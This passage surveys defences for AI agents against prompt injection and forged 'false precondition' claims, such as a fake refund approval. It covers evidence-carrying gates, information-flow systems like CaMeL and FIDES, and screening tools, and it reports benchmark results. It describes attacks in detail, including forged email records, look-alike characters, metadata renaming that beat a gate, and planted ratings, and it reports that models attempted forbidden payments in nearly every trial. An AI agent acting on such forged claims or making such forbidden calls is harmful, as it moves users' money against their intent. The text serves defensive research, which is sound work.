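Another GPT-5.4 judge, modelled on Progent, did much better. It blocked all 40 unsafe actions in a standard set, although with a sample this small the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. On 30 tasks designed to exploit its reasoning, it allowed seven unsafe actions. Four of these came from the six tasks in which the user's instruction named a plausible but untrusted website, such as one for paying an electricity bill. The judge's reasoning was that the user had asked for the payment. Two more came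 from the six tasks that cited an authority, such as a user saying the IT department had recommended a site.

These seven cases involve something like a false precondition, namely that the website is the right one. However, the user supplied the address, so it is debatable whether an agent should block the payment or ask about it. This judge is also different from Progent itself, which enforces rules on tool calls and which Choi and colleagues tested against forged records.

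### What the 7,488-task replay measures

The figures for the safety prompt come from a replay. Zhang, Zheng and Yang converted tasks and recorded runs from six benchmarks into a common format, with 7,488 tasks in the final set. GPT-5.4 planned the actions, and each defence then decided whether to allow them.

| Benchmark | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks | Unsafe tasks executed with the safety prompt |
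|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 131 | 2,789 | 52.06% |
| AgentDyn | 651 | 710 | 61.27% |
| VPI-Bench | 0 | 306 | 16.99% |
| SafeToolBench | 0 | 1,000 | 85.70% |
| DocVQA | 991 | 0 | – |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | 0 | – |

With no defence, the replay counted every unsafe task as executed, including all 2,789 from AgentDojo. When Choi and colleagues ran a GPT-5.2 agent on AgentDojo, it obeyed only 0.2% of the injected commands. GPT-5.4 is a newer model and seems unlikely to be so much easier to deceive. The replay therefore seems to start from an unsafe action and measure whether a defence stops it. That is a reasonable way to compare defences, but the rates do not estimate how often attackers succeed against real agents.

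The comparison between 50.96% and 85.70% has a more serious problem. All of the tasks without injections come from SafeToolBench, which Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for another purpose, yet Zhang, Zheng and Yang describe these tasks as cases where a false belief leads to the action. SafeToolBench contains 1,200 risky user requests covering privacy leaks, property damage, physical injury, and biased or offensive content. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes them as adversarial instructions.

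Xia and colleagues had GPT-4o write the requests, telling it to produce instructions that could cause safety risks through a user's own mistake. In the published examples, a user asks an agent to send his medical report to a group of colleagues, to transfer 100 yuan to the same person 100 times, to set the air conditioning to 0 degrees overnight, and to send a friend a racist video. These requests may be unwise or harmful, but the danger comes from doing what the user wants, not from a false fact given to the agent.

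Some of the other requests may involve a false precondition, but neither the definitions of the four risks nor the prompt used to generate the requests requires one. The tasks also fall outside the threat model of Zhang, Zheng and Yang, in which the user's instruction is trusted and the attacker controls only part of what the agent observes. The 85.70% is best read as the rate at which a system with a safety prompt carried out its own user's risky requests, not as evidence that false preconditions get past such prompts more easily than commands do.

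The same tasks affect the audit of unsupported claims, in which 49.6% of such claims reached execution despite the safety prompt. SafeToolBench supplied 100 of the audit's 500 tasks, and the other five benchmarks supplied the rest. The audit therefore covers more than risky requests, but its overall figure can't be taken as a success rate for false-precondition attacks.

### What detectors still stop

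Detectors remain useful against commands, and newer ones do considerably better than Prompt Guard 2 did on AgentDojo. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, which uses a model's attention, the internal weights that set how much each part of the input affects the output, to look for a passage that the model treated as an instruction when it chose a tool call. If AttnLocate finds one, it checks whether the passage's source had enough authority for that call.

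Across ten agent configurations, AttnLocate reached an average AUROC of 0.956. It caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent making 30 legitimate tool calls would trigger about two false alarms. AttnLocate also needs access to the model's internals, which companies using a closed model through its provider's service do not have.

The tests used instructions planted in tool results and tool descriptions, so they do not show whether AttnLocate would detect a false claim of approval. The model might well give that sentence a lot of attention, since the payment depends on it. But Gao and colleagues decide such cases by the source's authority, and the attacker's email has the same source type as Ana's. A policy that prevented any requester's email from influencing a payment would block both requests.

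As a model reads a tool result, Russinovich's CounterSteer adjusts the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to treat the text as an instruction. The defence does not decide whether the text is an attack. On AgentDojo, it reduced the rate of successful attacks on five open-weight models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. None of 2,052 replayed attacks by human testers succeeded.

The defence only partly resisted attacks that changed a value in an otherwise legitimate tool call. When Russinovich examined the model's activations as it read the planted text, he could not find the decision to use the attacker's value. He could detect the decision only when the model wrote the value into the tool call, and adjusting the activations at that point did not remove it. He concludes that such attacks should be countered with controls on where each tool-call argument came from.

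Resistance to planted commands does not carry over to forged records, so a developer's published figure for prompt injection applies to false preconditions only if the test included them.

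## Requiring outside evidence for each precondition

If a program looks up the approval in the finance system before any money moves, it can distinguish Ana's request from the attacker's without judging the wording of either email. Zhang, Zheng and Yang used this idea to build a defence they call an *evidence-carrying agent*. The model may propose any action, but nothing it writes counts as evidence that the action is allowed.

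### From proposal to decision

The agent's program handles each action in four steps.

1. *Proposal.* The model reads its context and proposes a tool call, such as a click or an email.
2. *Schema.* The program looks up the *action schema*, a list of the predicates that must hold for an action of this type. People fix the schemas in advance, so nothing the agent reads during a task can change them.
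3. *Certificates.* Checkers outside the model examine the evidence. For each predicate they can confirm, they issue a *certificate*, a typed record that vouches for that predicate.
4. *Decision.* The *gate*, which is ordinary program code, compares the certificates with the schema. It allows the action if every predicate has an acceptable certificate. Otherwise it blocks the action or asks the user.

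A certificate records the type of evidence, the predicate it supports, a confidence score and a trust label. The gate accepts it only if the confidence is high enough and the label is one of three: trusted, trusted observation or trusted user. With $G_a$ for the predicates in the schema of action $a$, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of certificates, the rule is

$$\text{allow}(a) \iff \text{every } p \in G_a \text{ has an acceptable certificate in } \mathcal{E}$$

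The precondition that an instruction came from the user requires the "trusted user" label specifically. The forged reply that deceived Michelle's assistant should not get this label, because it arrived inside someone else's email.

The published system has three checkers for web pages and documents. One parses a page's HTML. Another uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in a screenshot or scan. The third reads the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. None of them calls a language model, and collecting the certificates for a task takes less than 200 milliseconds.

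A certificate can go out of date. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that change a page between the agent's screenshot and its click. The gate must therefore check when the checker made its observation and whether anything has changed since.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang wrote schemas for five actions: clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending a message and extracting data from a document. Each schema has three or four predicates. The predicates for a click are that the page element is what the agent takes it for, that clicking it fits the user's task, and that the content behind the action comes from a safe source. Checking the first predicate could have stopped an agent from clicking the fake "Read More" button that Choi and colleagues planted in a product review, if the checker consulted the browser program's own table of identifiers.

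Sending an email needs a different list of preconditions, because the harm depends on who receives what. A sensible schema would require that the user asked for the email, that the address belongs to the person the user meant, and that the message contains nothing that person should not see.

### The refund request at the gate

None of the five schemas covers payments, so this example uses a hypothetical one. Suppose the user tells the agent to pay the requests that the finance system lists as approved, and the agent proposes to pay both Ana and the attacker.

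| Predicate | Where the checker looks | Attacker's request | Ana's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for payments of this kind | The user's own message | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| This request has an approval | The finance system | Not confirmed | Confirmed |
| The sum is the approved sum | The finance system | Not confirmed | Confirmed |
| The account belongs to the employee named in the request | The payroll records | Not confirmed | Confirmed |

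The gate allows the payment to Ana and blocks the attacker. A checker could truthfully certify that the attacker's email contains a statement about an approval, but the certificate would have an untrusted label, so the gate would reject it. A fake finance record inside the email fails for the same reason. A true but misleading note that the status "pending" can be a day out of date also fails, because the gate checks for an approval and does not process arguments about what "pending" means.

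If the finance system is offline when Ana's request comes up, the gate holds her payment too, even though her department head approved it. The gate is therefore stricter than a check for factual errors. *StateMirror* (2026), which is meant to detect coding agents' own mistakes, counts a tool call as hallucinated when a predicate it assumes is false in the current state. Ana's payment would pass that test because the approval exists, but the gate can't confirm the approval while the finance system is offline.

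Now suppose the attacker learns the number of Ana's approved request and sends an email that cites it, with the correct sum and his own account number. Only the last predicate blocks the payment. If the person who wrote the schema had left it out, every other check would have passed and the gate would have paid the attacker.

### The error bound

Zhang, Zheng and Yang identify three ways in which an unsupported claim can still get an action through. The schema can omit a predicate that matters, as in the last example. A fault in the implementation can let an action bypass the gate. Or a checker can issue a certificate for a predicate that has no support, which is a false positive. Let $\delta_{\text{schema}}$ be the probability of an omission, $\delta_{\text{impl}}$ the probability of a bypass, $U(a)$ the set of the action's unsupported predicates, and $\epsilon_p$ the false-positive rate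 for predicate $p$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{an unsupported claim gets } a \text{ through}) \;\le\; \delta_{\text{schema}} + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \sum_{p \in U(a)} \epsilon_p$$

To take some invented values, suppose the schema for payments omits something important with probability 0.02, the implementation fails with probability 0.001, and two predicates are unsupported, each with a false-positive rate of 0.01. The bound is

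$$0.02 + 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.041$$

so at most about four such payments in 100 would go through. The three kinds of failure need not be independent, because the probability that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

The bound can be tightened. The gate requires a certificate for both unsupported predicates, so both checkers would have to be wrong about the same payment. The probability of that is at most 0.01, which would lower the total to 0.031.

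A more serious problem is that attackers choose which kind of attack to use. When Zhang, Zheng and Yang attacked their own checkers, each kind of attack fooled the targeted checker either every time or never. A checker that errs 1% of the time on average across a hundred kinds of attack may err every time on the one kind the attacker picks. An average false-positive rate is therefore a reasonable guide to honest mistakes, such as a misread scan, but a poor guide to deliberate deception.

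### Several checkers for one predicate

Both the HTML checker and the OCR checker can confirm what a button on a page says. If the gate requires both to agree, an attacker has to fool both. When their errors are independent, the false-positive rate for the predicate is the product of the rates of the individual checkers:

$$\epsilon_p = \prod_v \epsilon_p^{(v)}$$

Two checkers that each err once in 100 cases would then err together once in 10,000.

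Zhang, Zheng and Yang assume that the checkers' errors are *pairwise* independent, which means that for any two checkers, an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. This justifies multiplying the error rates of two checkers, but not of three. Suppose three checkers each err once in 100 cases, and whenever two of them err together, the third errs as well. Any two err together once in 10,000 cases, as pairwise independence requires, so all three also err together once in 10,000 cases. Multiplying the three error rates gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100. Multiplication is valid if the errors are *mutually* independent, meaning that errors by any group of checkers leave the others' error rates unchanged.

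Two checkers are unlikely to be independent when one attacker controls what both read. An attacker who writes a web page determines its appearance and its HTML, from which the browser builds the accessibility tree, so he can revise the page until it fools every checker. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a second model cross-checking the screenshot against the page's structure still failed when an attacker optimised against both.

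Zhang, Zheng and Yang also tried attacks on two checkers at a time. None of 300 attacks succeeded against checkers they had already hardened, while all 100 succeeded against an accessibility-tree checker and an OCR checker without the relevant fixes. Both results match the product rule, but each checker alone failed either never or always, so the results would match the rule however closely the checkers' errors depended on each other. Testing the rule would require checkers that fail only some of the time. The results do support the researchers' conclusion that each checker has to be secure on its own and that having several is no substitute.

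### How to read a zero

The gate let no unsafe action through in any of the main tests. The strength of this result depends on the number of attempts and on where the certificates came from.

If the true failure rate is low, a small test will often find no failures at all. Zhang, Zheng and Yang therefore give an upper limit for each zero, using the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. With no failures in $n$ attempts, the 95% interval runs from zero to

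$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} \approx \frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

For 140 attempts, this is 2.67%. A gate that failed at that rate would get through 140 attempts without a failure in only about one of every 44 tests.

| Test | Source of the certificates | Unsafe actions allowed | Upper limit | Safe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded plans | Idealised labels | 0 of 4,805 | 0.08% | 100% |
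| Attacks on the checkers | The checkers, under attack | 0 of 1,700 | 0.22% | – |
| End-to-end tasks | Generated pages and documents | 0 of 140 | 2.67% | 60 of 60 |
| Browser tasks | Pages in a running browser | 0 of 85 | 4.3% | 30 of 35 |

The replay has the lowest upper limit but is the weakest evidence about security. The gate received certificates with idealised trust labels, so the result of zero shows only that the code applies its rule. Removing parts of the system was more informative. When the researchers let the model issue its own certificates, ignored the trust labels or weakened the schemas, every unsafe action went through.

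The audit of unsupported claims has a similar problem. With the gate, none of the 1,103 claims reached execution, compared with 547 when the only defence was a safety prompt. But the audit used the trust label on a claim's certificate to decide whether the claim was supported, and the gate uses the same labels to decide what to block. If the checkers had wrongly given a false claim a trusted label, the audit would have counted it as supported and missed the error. The claims also came from only 400 tasks, so they are not 1,103 separate tests.

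A result of zero forbidden calls getting through can be useful even when the gate's design guarantees it, because models often attempt such calls. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a gate that requires a signed token before any high-risk call. With a forged record in its context, GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden call in every trial, and GPT-4.1-mini did in 99.4%. The gate rejected every attempt. The paper describes this zero as true "by construction" and reports the attempts separately, which shows how many calls the gate blocked. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted the call, so its trials did not test the gate.

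### Attacks on the checkers

Once a system relies on its checkers instead of the model, attacks on the checkers are a more demanding test. Zhang, Zheng and Yang wrote 1,500 attacks, 100 in each of 15 categories, designed to obtain a trusted certificate for an unsupported predicate. In the first round, 15% of them got past the gate.

They then made four fixes. The HTML checker now compares a page's statement about where its content came from with the page's structure. Two fixes deal with look-alike letters, one by using a standard table of confusable characters and the other by comparing images. The fourth checks whether elements in the accessibility tree exist in the page. With these fixes and two categories added, none of 1,700 attacks got through. Removing the image comparison let all 100 attacks of one kind through again, and removing the accessibility-tree check let through 25 of another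 100.

The upper limit of 0.22% is too low an estimate for future attacks. The formula treats the 1,700 attacks as independent samples of everything an attacker might try, but they are 17 ideas with 100 variations each, and the variations in a category nearly always succeeded or failed together. If each category counts as one observation, the upper limit is about 18%. The researchers also knew these attacks when they designed the fixes, and they don't claim that the checkers would withstand new ones.

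The individual checkers did worse than the gate. After the fixes, four of the five kinds of attack on the accessibility tree still fooled the checker that relies on it every time. The gate still stopped these attacks, presumably because the other checkers did not confirm what the tree showed. In those cases, an attacker who found a new way to fool the other checkers would get past the gate.

### Complete tasks

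The end-to-end test covered 200 generated tasks: 60 safe ones, 70 with an injected command and 70 that relied on a false precondition. All three checkers extracted their own evidence. The gate blocked every unsafe action and allowed every safe one. When it consulted only one checker, 40% of the false-precondition attacks got through, so requiring several checkers to agree mattered in this test, whether or not the product rule holds. The gate had no failures on the 70 false-precondition tasks, which alone put an upper limit of 5.2% on the failure rate for such attacks.

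The browser test was smaller but more realistic, because the checkers read live pages in a running browser. It had 35 safe tasks, 40 with injected commands and 45 with false preconditions, such as fake government portals. The gate blocked all 85 unsafe actions, but it also blocked 5 of the 35 safe ones, allowing 85.7%. With so few tasks, the true share of actions allowed could be as high as 7.9% for false-precondition tasks and between about 71% and 94% for safe tasks.

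The five safe actions that the system held back would all have opened pages whose domains it could not verify, so it asked the user about them. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies similar checks for agents that make honest mistakes, explains that such false alarms arise only when a check compares an action with an imperfect reference rather than an exact source. A list of trusted domains is an imperfect reference because it is bound to be incomplete.

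The gate's strictness about domains also helped it block all 30 tasks written to exploit the judge modelled on Progent, including the seven that the judge had allowed. The judge reasoned about whether each site made sense, while the gate checked whether its domain was on the list. The gate would also block the genuine website of a small electricity company until someone added its domain.

In a simulation, the attacker could also see the gate's refusals and retry up to five times, but no unsafe action went through in 200 tasks. Rewording did not help the false-precondition attacks because a certificate's trust label depends on the text's source, not its persuasiveness.

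### When the structure itself is false

In a stress test, Zhang, Zheng and Yang made 1,093 alterations to 200 unsafe tasks before a parser turned them into certificates. None of the 493 changes to the content, such as look-alike or invisible characters, got an action past the gate. But removing or renaming the metadata fields that describe the content got an action through in 428 of 600 attempts, or 71%.

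The researchers argue that an attacker could do this only if he had already compromised the infrastructure. For an email service that is largely right, since someone who sends an email cannot rename the service's fields. An ordinary parser would also not mistake the forged email records that fool language models for real ones, because it processes the backslashes as escape characters. But some tools return plain text without escape characters, and a checker that parsed it could mistake a stranger's comment for the maintainer's, just as the coding agents did. It would be safer for the checker to query the service directly than to use the version that the tool prepared for the model.

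The parser also seems to have filled some missing fields with a trusted value, since 428 altered tasks went through. Under the gate's rule, a missing field should count as missing evidence and block the action.

### Who writes the schemas

The five schemas cover a browser, email and documents. A company that connects an agent to its payroll or cloud provider needs a schema for every tool that can do damage, and having a model write them would be convenient.

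Zhang, Zheng and Yang tried this with GPT-5.4 on 12 new tools, for which experts had defined 50 predicates. The model's schemas contained 46% of the predicates when only exact matches counted, and 88% when predicates that matched in meaning when grouped together also counted.

An omission rate per predicate understates the problem, because a schema fails if it lacks even one predicate that an attacker can exploit. The tools had about four predicates each. If the model finds each predicate with probability 0.46, independently of the others, the probability that a schema with four is complete is

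$$0.46^4 \approx 0.045$$

so about 96% of the schemas would omit something. Even at 88%, about 40% would. Misses may cluster in the harder tools, in which case more of the schemas would be complete. Not every omission leads to harm, either. But the term $\delta_{\text{schema}}$ in the error bound refers to whole schemas, so for a schema that nobody has reviewed, the honest value is probably far above the 0.02 in the worked example.

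The researchers then repaired the schemas. On the looser count, the model had found 44 of the 50 predicates. Attacking the schemas to expose gaps added four more, and an expert supplied the last two, spending less than a minute per tool. The final score of 100% means only that the schemas matched a list that experts had also written, so they could still be missing a predicate that nobody thought of.

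In other work on automatic rule writing, a person also checks the result. *AIR* (2026) had GPT-5 write safety rules for three types of agent. The rules worked well overall, but some were too close to the examples in the prompt and others were too abstract to apply to a concrete risk. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a model once to compile a company's written policy into rules, which ordinary code then applies to every tool call. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent sometimes tried to pay the attacker's account, and the code refused every such call.

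### Similar gates on working agents

No one seems to have independently replicated the evidence-carrying agent. But other teams have built gates on the same principle and tested them on agents carrying out tasks, which gives a better idea of the drawbacks.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and an attacker plants a note in a tool's output claiming that the customer has already approved charging the price difference to a particular gift card. The system never accepts text in tool outputs as evidence. It looks for the card in the shop's own database and for the customer's confirmation in its own log, finds neither, and refuses the call. It also records which version of the database it checked,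 so that an old approval cannot justify an action after the facts have changed.

The researchers tested LeanGuard on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, using the DTap prompt-injection benchmark. With LeanGuard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents in this test had permission only to read data and no way to obtain other permissions, so LeanGuard blocked legitimate changes along with harmful ones. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

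On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service without attackers, the agents could obtain the missing evidence, for example by asking the customer to confirm. Without the gate, at least 33 calls that the policy forbade went through. The agents still attempted such calls with LeanGuard in place, but it blocked them all. They completed 70.9% of tasks with the gate and 72.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Although the two benchmarks differ in many ways, the results suggest that how much a gate hinders honest requests depends largely on whether agents can obtain the evidence for them.

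LeanGuard comes with a proof that its code decides every case as the formal policy requires. This reduces $\delta_{\text{impl}}$ in the error bound but not the other two terms. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof cannot detect when the policy's authors have left out a rule. Some of the evidence was also false, because a separate model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action and sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. A gate on tool calls also cannot stop an attack that only needs the agent to say something false. Such attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without the gate.

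Gates can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline's customer-service agent whose tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. Adding four simple gates that read the database before each change raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. The study included no attacker, so it did not test whether the gates resist deception. One gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but another was right only 5% of the time. If a gate crashes, it lets the call through, whereas LeanGuard refuses it. Reddy and colleagues chose this design to avoid blocking legitimate calls, but an attacker who could crash a gate would get past it.

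It also matters where a program checks a precondition. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared two ways of requiring that an agent verify a customer's identity before changing a record. When the program restricted what the agent could do in each phase of the conversation, 4 of 90 runs contained an unauthorised change. When it checked for verification at every call to change data, none of 96 runs did.

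*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the model must state its grounds for an action in fixed fields, such as the purpose, recipient and amount, and a server compares them with facts that it holds independently. The server refuses the action if it finds a contradiction, and sends it to a person for review if a fact is missing or uncertain. In a test of 136 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, the server admitted none of the 96 with a clear contradiction. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that compromise the source of the facts. For example, an attacker who can enter an approval in the finance system would get a valid certificate for a payment that nobody approved.

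## Tracking where data came from

A gate that looks up preconditions needs a schema for every kind of action and a checker for every predicate. A more general approach is *information-flow control*, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s to stop programs from leaking secrets. The agent's program labels each piece of data with who could have written it, and anything made from that data inherits the label. The program checks the labels before it runs a tool, so it doesn't have to decide whether a sentence is a command, a lie or an honest report.

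### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two ways to label data for this purpose. A simple label has two values, trusted and untrusted. A finer one lists everyone who could have written the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets both lists:

$$\{\text{Ana}\} \sqcup \{\text{department head}\} = \{\text{Ana},\ \text{department head}\}$$

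With the simple label, the result is untrusted if any part of it is.

Before a consequential action such as a payment, the program checks that

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \text{trusted}$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool, and $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels of the values passed to it, such as the sum and the account number.

It is hard to tell which parts of its context a language model used, so the program gives the model's output the labels of everything the model read. As a result, an ordinary agent that has opened one email from a stranger can no longer make any payments. Two designs from 2025 avoid this by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

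Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's *privileged* model chooses the actions by writing a program for the user's task. A *quarantined* model extracts from emails any values the program needs, and an interpreter runs the program and applies a policy to each tool call.

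The other is FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built. If a tool result would make the planning model's context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have an isolated model answer a question about the contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, where the attacks are planted commands. In tests with two models from 2024, it also completed more tasks than a basic agent using the same model under the same kind of enforcement, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1.

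### The refund example with a fixed plan

Suppose the user asks for payment of the refund requests that the department head has approved. CaMeL's privileged model, which has not seen the inbox, might write this plan:

1. Fetch the refund requests from the inbox.
2. For each request, have the quarantined model find out whether the department head approved it.
3. If she did, look up the sum and the account number in the company's records and make the payment.

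The attacker cannot add a step to the plan, so a planted command to forward the inbox has no effect. But the plan already contains the payment he wants. The quarantined model reads his email and returns "approved", and the program goes on to step 3.

The policy determines whether the payment goes through. In the table below, the attacker is an employee with an unapproved claim on file, so only the approval is false. Ana's claim is identical except that the department head approved it.

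| What the policy checks | Where the plan reads the approval | Attacker's request | Ana's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Requester's email | Paid | Paid |
| The sum and the account number | Requester's email | Paid | Paid |
| Also the data that led to the payment | Requester's email | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same, but any yes-or-no answer is acceptable | Requester's email | Paid | Paid |
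| Also the data that led to the payment | Finance system | Blocked | Paid |

Checking only the sum and the account number fails because both are genuine. The email affects only whether the payment happens. This is called an *implicit flow*, and CaMeL tracks it only in its strict mode. FIDES uses $\ell_f$ to treat the decision to pay as untrusted once the planning model has received an answer taken from an untrusted email.

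Costa and colleagues describe the exception for yes-or-no answers as optional. They reason that an attacker who controls a single bit can do little with it, because one bit cannot carry a command or an account number. In the refund example, however, one bit is all the attacker needs. Garby and colleagues note that this option was off in FIDES's own evaluation.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use the refund example to argue that a defence which cuts off all outside content will also ignore genuine approvals. In the third row, such a defence ignores Ana's approval. In the last row, she gets her refund because the plan reads the approval from a record that requesters cannot edit.

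If the department head approves requests by email, a policy that treats the whole inbox as untrusted will reject her approvals. The program could instead label each piece of data with the names of everyone who might have written it. Since the mail service verifies the sender's address, her message could carry her name alone, and the policy could accept it. But the quarantined model would have to read each email separately. If it read the whole inbox at once, every answer would carry every sender's name, and the policy would reject her approval along with the attacker's claim.

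### Later tests of these designs

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that it completed fewer runs with its policies than without them. The number fell from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. The policies stopped every attack in the runs that finished, while a few attacks succeeded without them.

The researchers also built their own agent, Randori, which completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies. It managed this partly because its planning model is allowed to *endorse* data, or relabel an untrusted value as trusted. The model chooses what to endorse while writing the plan, before it processes any outside text. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

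Across the three models, only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The plan endorsed the file because the task required it. Removing the endorsement would block the attack but also make the task impossible. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's threat model excludes this case, and they regard such cases as the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences.

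The rate of two in 1,296 is weak evidence about false-precondition attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the user's plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. The plan itself could have carried out the attack in only the other 47. False-precondition attacks are always of this kind, which is harder to stop, because they use an action that the user's task already allows.

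Garby and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "pay" and changes it to "hold" if the email reports no approval. CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the change happens. If an attacker's email reports an approval, the variable stays at "pay" and keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the email. An attacker cannot make the privileged model write the plan this way, but the model might do so by chance. The researchers built Randori on an interpreter for which they have a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of gap.

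Two other papers extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts it to systems of several agents and has the same gap. It also acknowledges that untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan the program takes, which it calls "branch steering". The false approval does this when it sends the program to the payment step. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time. CaMeL therefore has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, such as that every approved request must eventually be paid.

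### Separating trusted and untrusted fields

Costa and colleagues let a tool label each field of an email separately, so that the trusted sender field doesn't share a label with the untrusted body. Ordinary code reads the field boundaries, so a forged record in the body keeps the body's untrusted label, even if a quarantined model later wrongly treats it as a second email. This protection fails if the label is lost when the model extracts a value, as happened in the version of CaMeL that Choi and colleagues tested.

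Many agents use a single model to read everything, and for these Choi and colleagues proposed randomisation. In JSON, they added six random characters to the end of each field name and told the model to trust only names with the right ending. For web pages, they used random element identifiers, as ChatGPT Atlas does.

The next table shows how this affected ordinary JSON questions, and what happened on web pages when the attacker somehow had the right identifier.

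| Model | Correct JSON answers, no defence | Correct JSON answers, randomised | Web attack success, no defence | Web attack success, identifier known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% | 83.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 74.1% | 33.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 78.6% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% | 83.9% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
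| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 83.9% | 93.3% | 100.0% |

Randomisation made the two Claude models less accurate on JSON and hardly affected the others. On web pages, the defence depends on secret identifiers. Attackers who had the right identifier did better against four of the models than they did with no defence, possibly because a random identifier looks more authentic than a number. The web samples are small, but developers should still make sure identifiers never appear where outsiders can read them.

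In JSON, forged records succeeded at most 3.0% of the time even when they had the right ending, so keeping the ending secret cannot explain the low success rate. Telling the models to check the field names may have made them read the structure more carefully.

Stripping possible delimiters from untrusted fields did more damage to useful work. On web pages, the share of correct answers fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%, and up to 26.7% of attacks still succeeded. Choi and colleagues also suggest training models to distinguish trusted from untrusted data, but they did not test this.

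Randomisation needs named fields or identifiers, so it cannot protect plain text. It also does not protect against an outright lie like the one in the refund email.

### Screening claims by their source

PIPES, a system from August 2026, is designed to catch lies of this kind before the agent reads them. Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026), in *PIPES*, assume that the attacker controls one component of a tool's response, such as a field or the body of an email. If $o_t$ is the genuine response at step $t$, $f$ is the component and $p$ is the attacker's text, the agent receives

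$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t[f \leftarrow p]$$

which means that $p$ replaces the contents of $f$ and everything else stays the same. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the agent's instructions or its tools.

In one example, a user wants mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant is rated 3.9 and a competitor's is rated 4.5. Restaurants can write their own descriptive tags, so the attacker uses his tags to claim that the platform rates him at 4.9. The agent believes this and orders from him. A second model that reviews the agent's actions approves the order because it appears to be what the user asked for.

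PIPES handles each response in four steps.

1. *Division.* It splits the response into units. In structured data, a unit is a field. In emails, files and web pages, it is everything that comes from one source, such as a whole email.
2. *Expectations.* It attaches to each unit what it knows about the source and a *prior*, which describes what the unit should contain. For fields with a stable purpose, the prior is fixed in advance; a restaurant's tags, for example, should describe its food. For open-ended content, the prior also depends on why the agent wanted it. An agent that opens the inbox to find a login code from GitHub should expect a code, and should expect it from GitHub.
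3. *Assessment.* A language model lists the units that go beyond their prior or contradict a more trusted source. The false rating does both.
4. *Response.* The developer decides whether to remove these units, add a warning, block the whole response or refer it to a person. In the tests, PIPES removed them.

The agent can still read strangers' emails, because data is not a violation just because it comes from an untrusted source. In the refund example, PIPES might flag the attacker's email because a requester has no authority to establish what the department head decided. It would then flag Ana's email too, since the check does not depend on whether the claim is true. If it removed both emails, the agent would never learn that Ana had asked for a refund. If it attached a warning instead, the agent could look elsewhere for the department head's approval.

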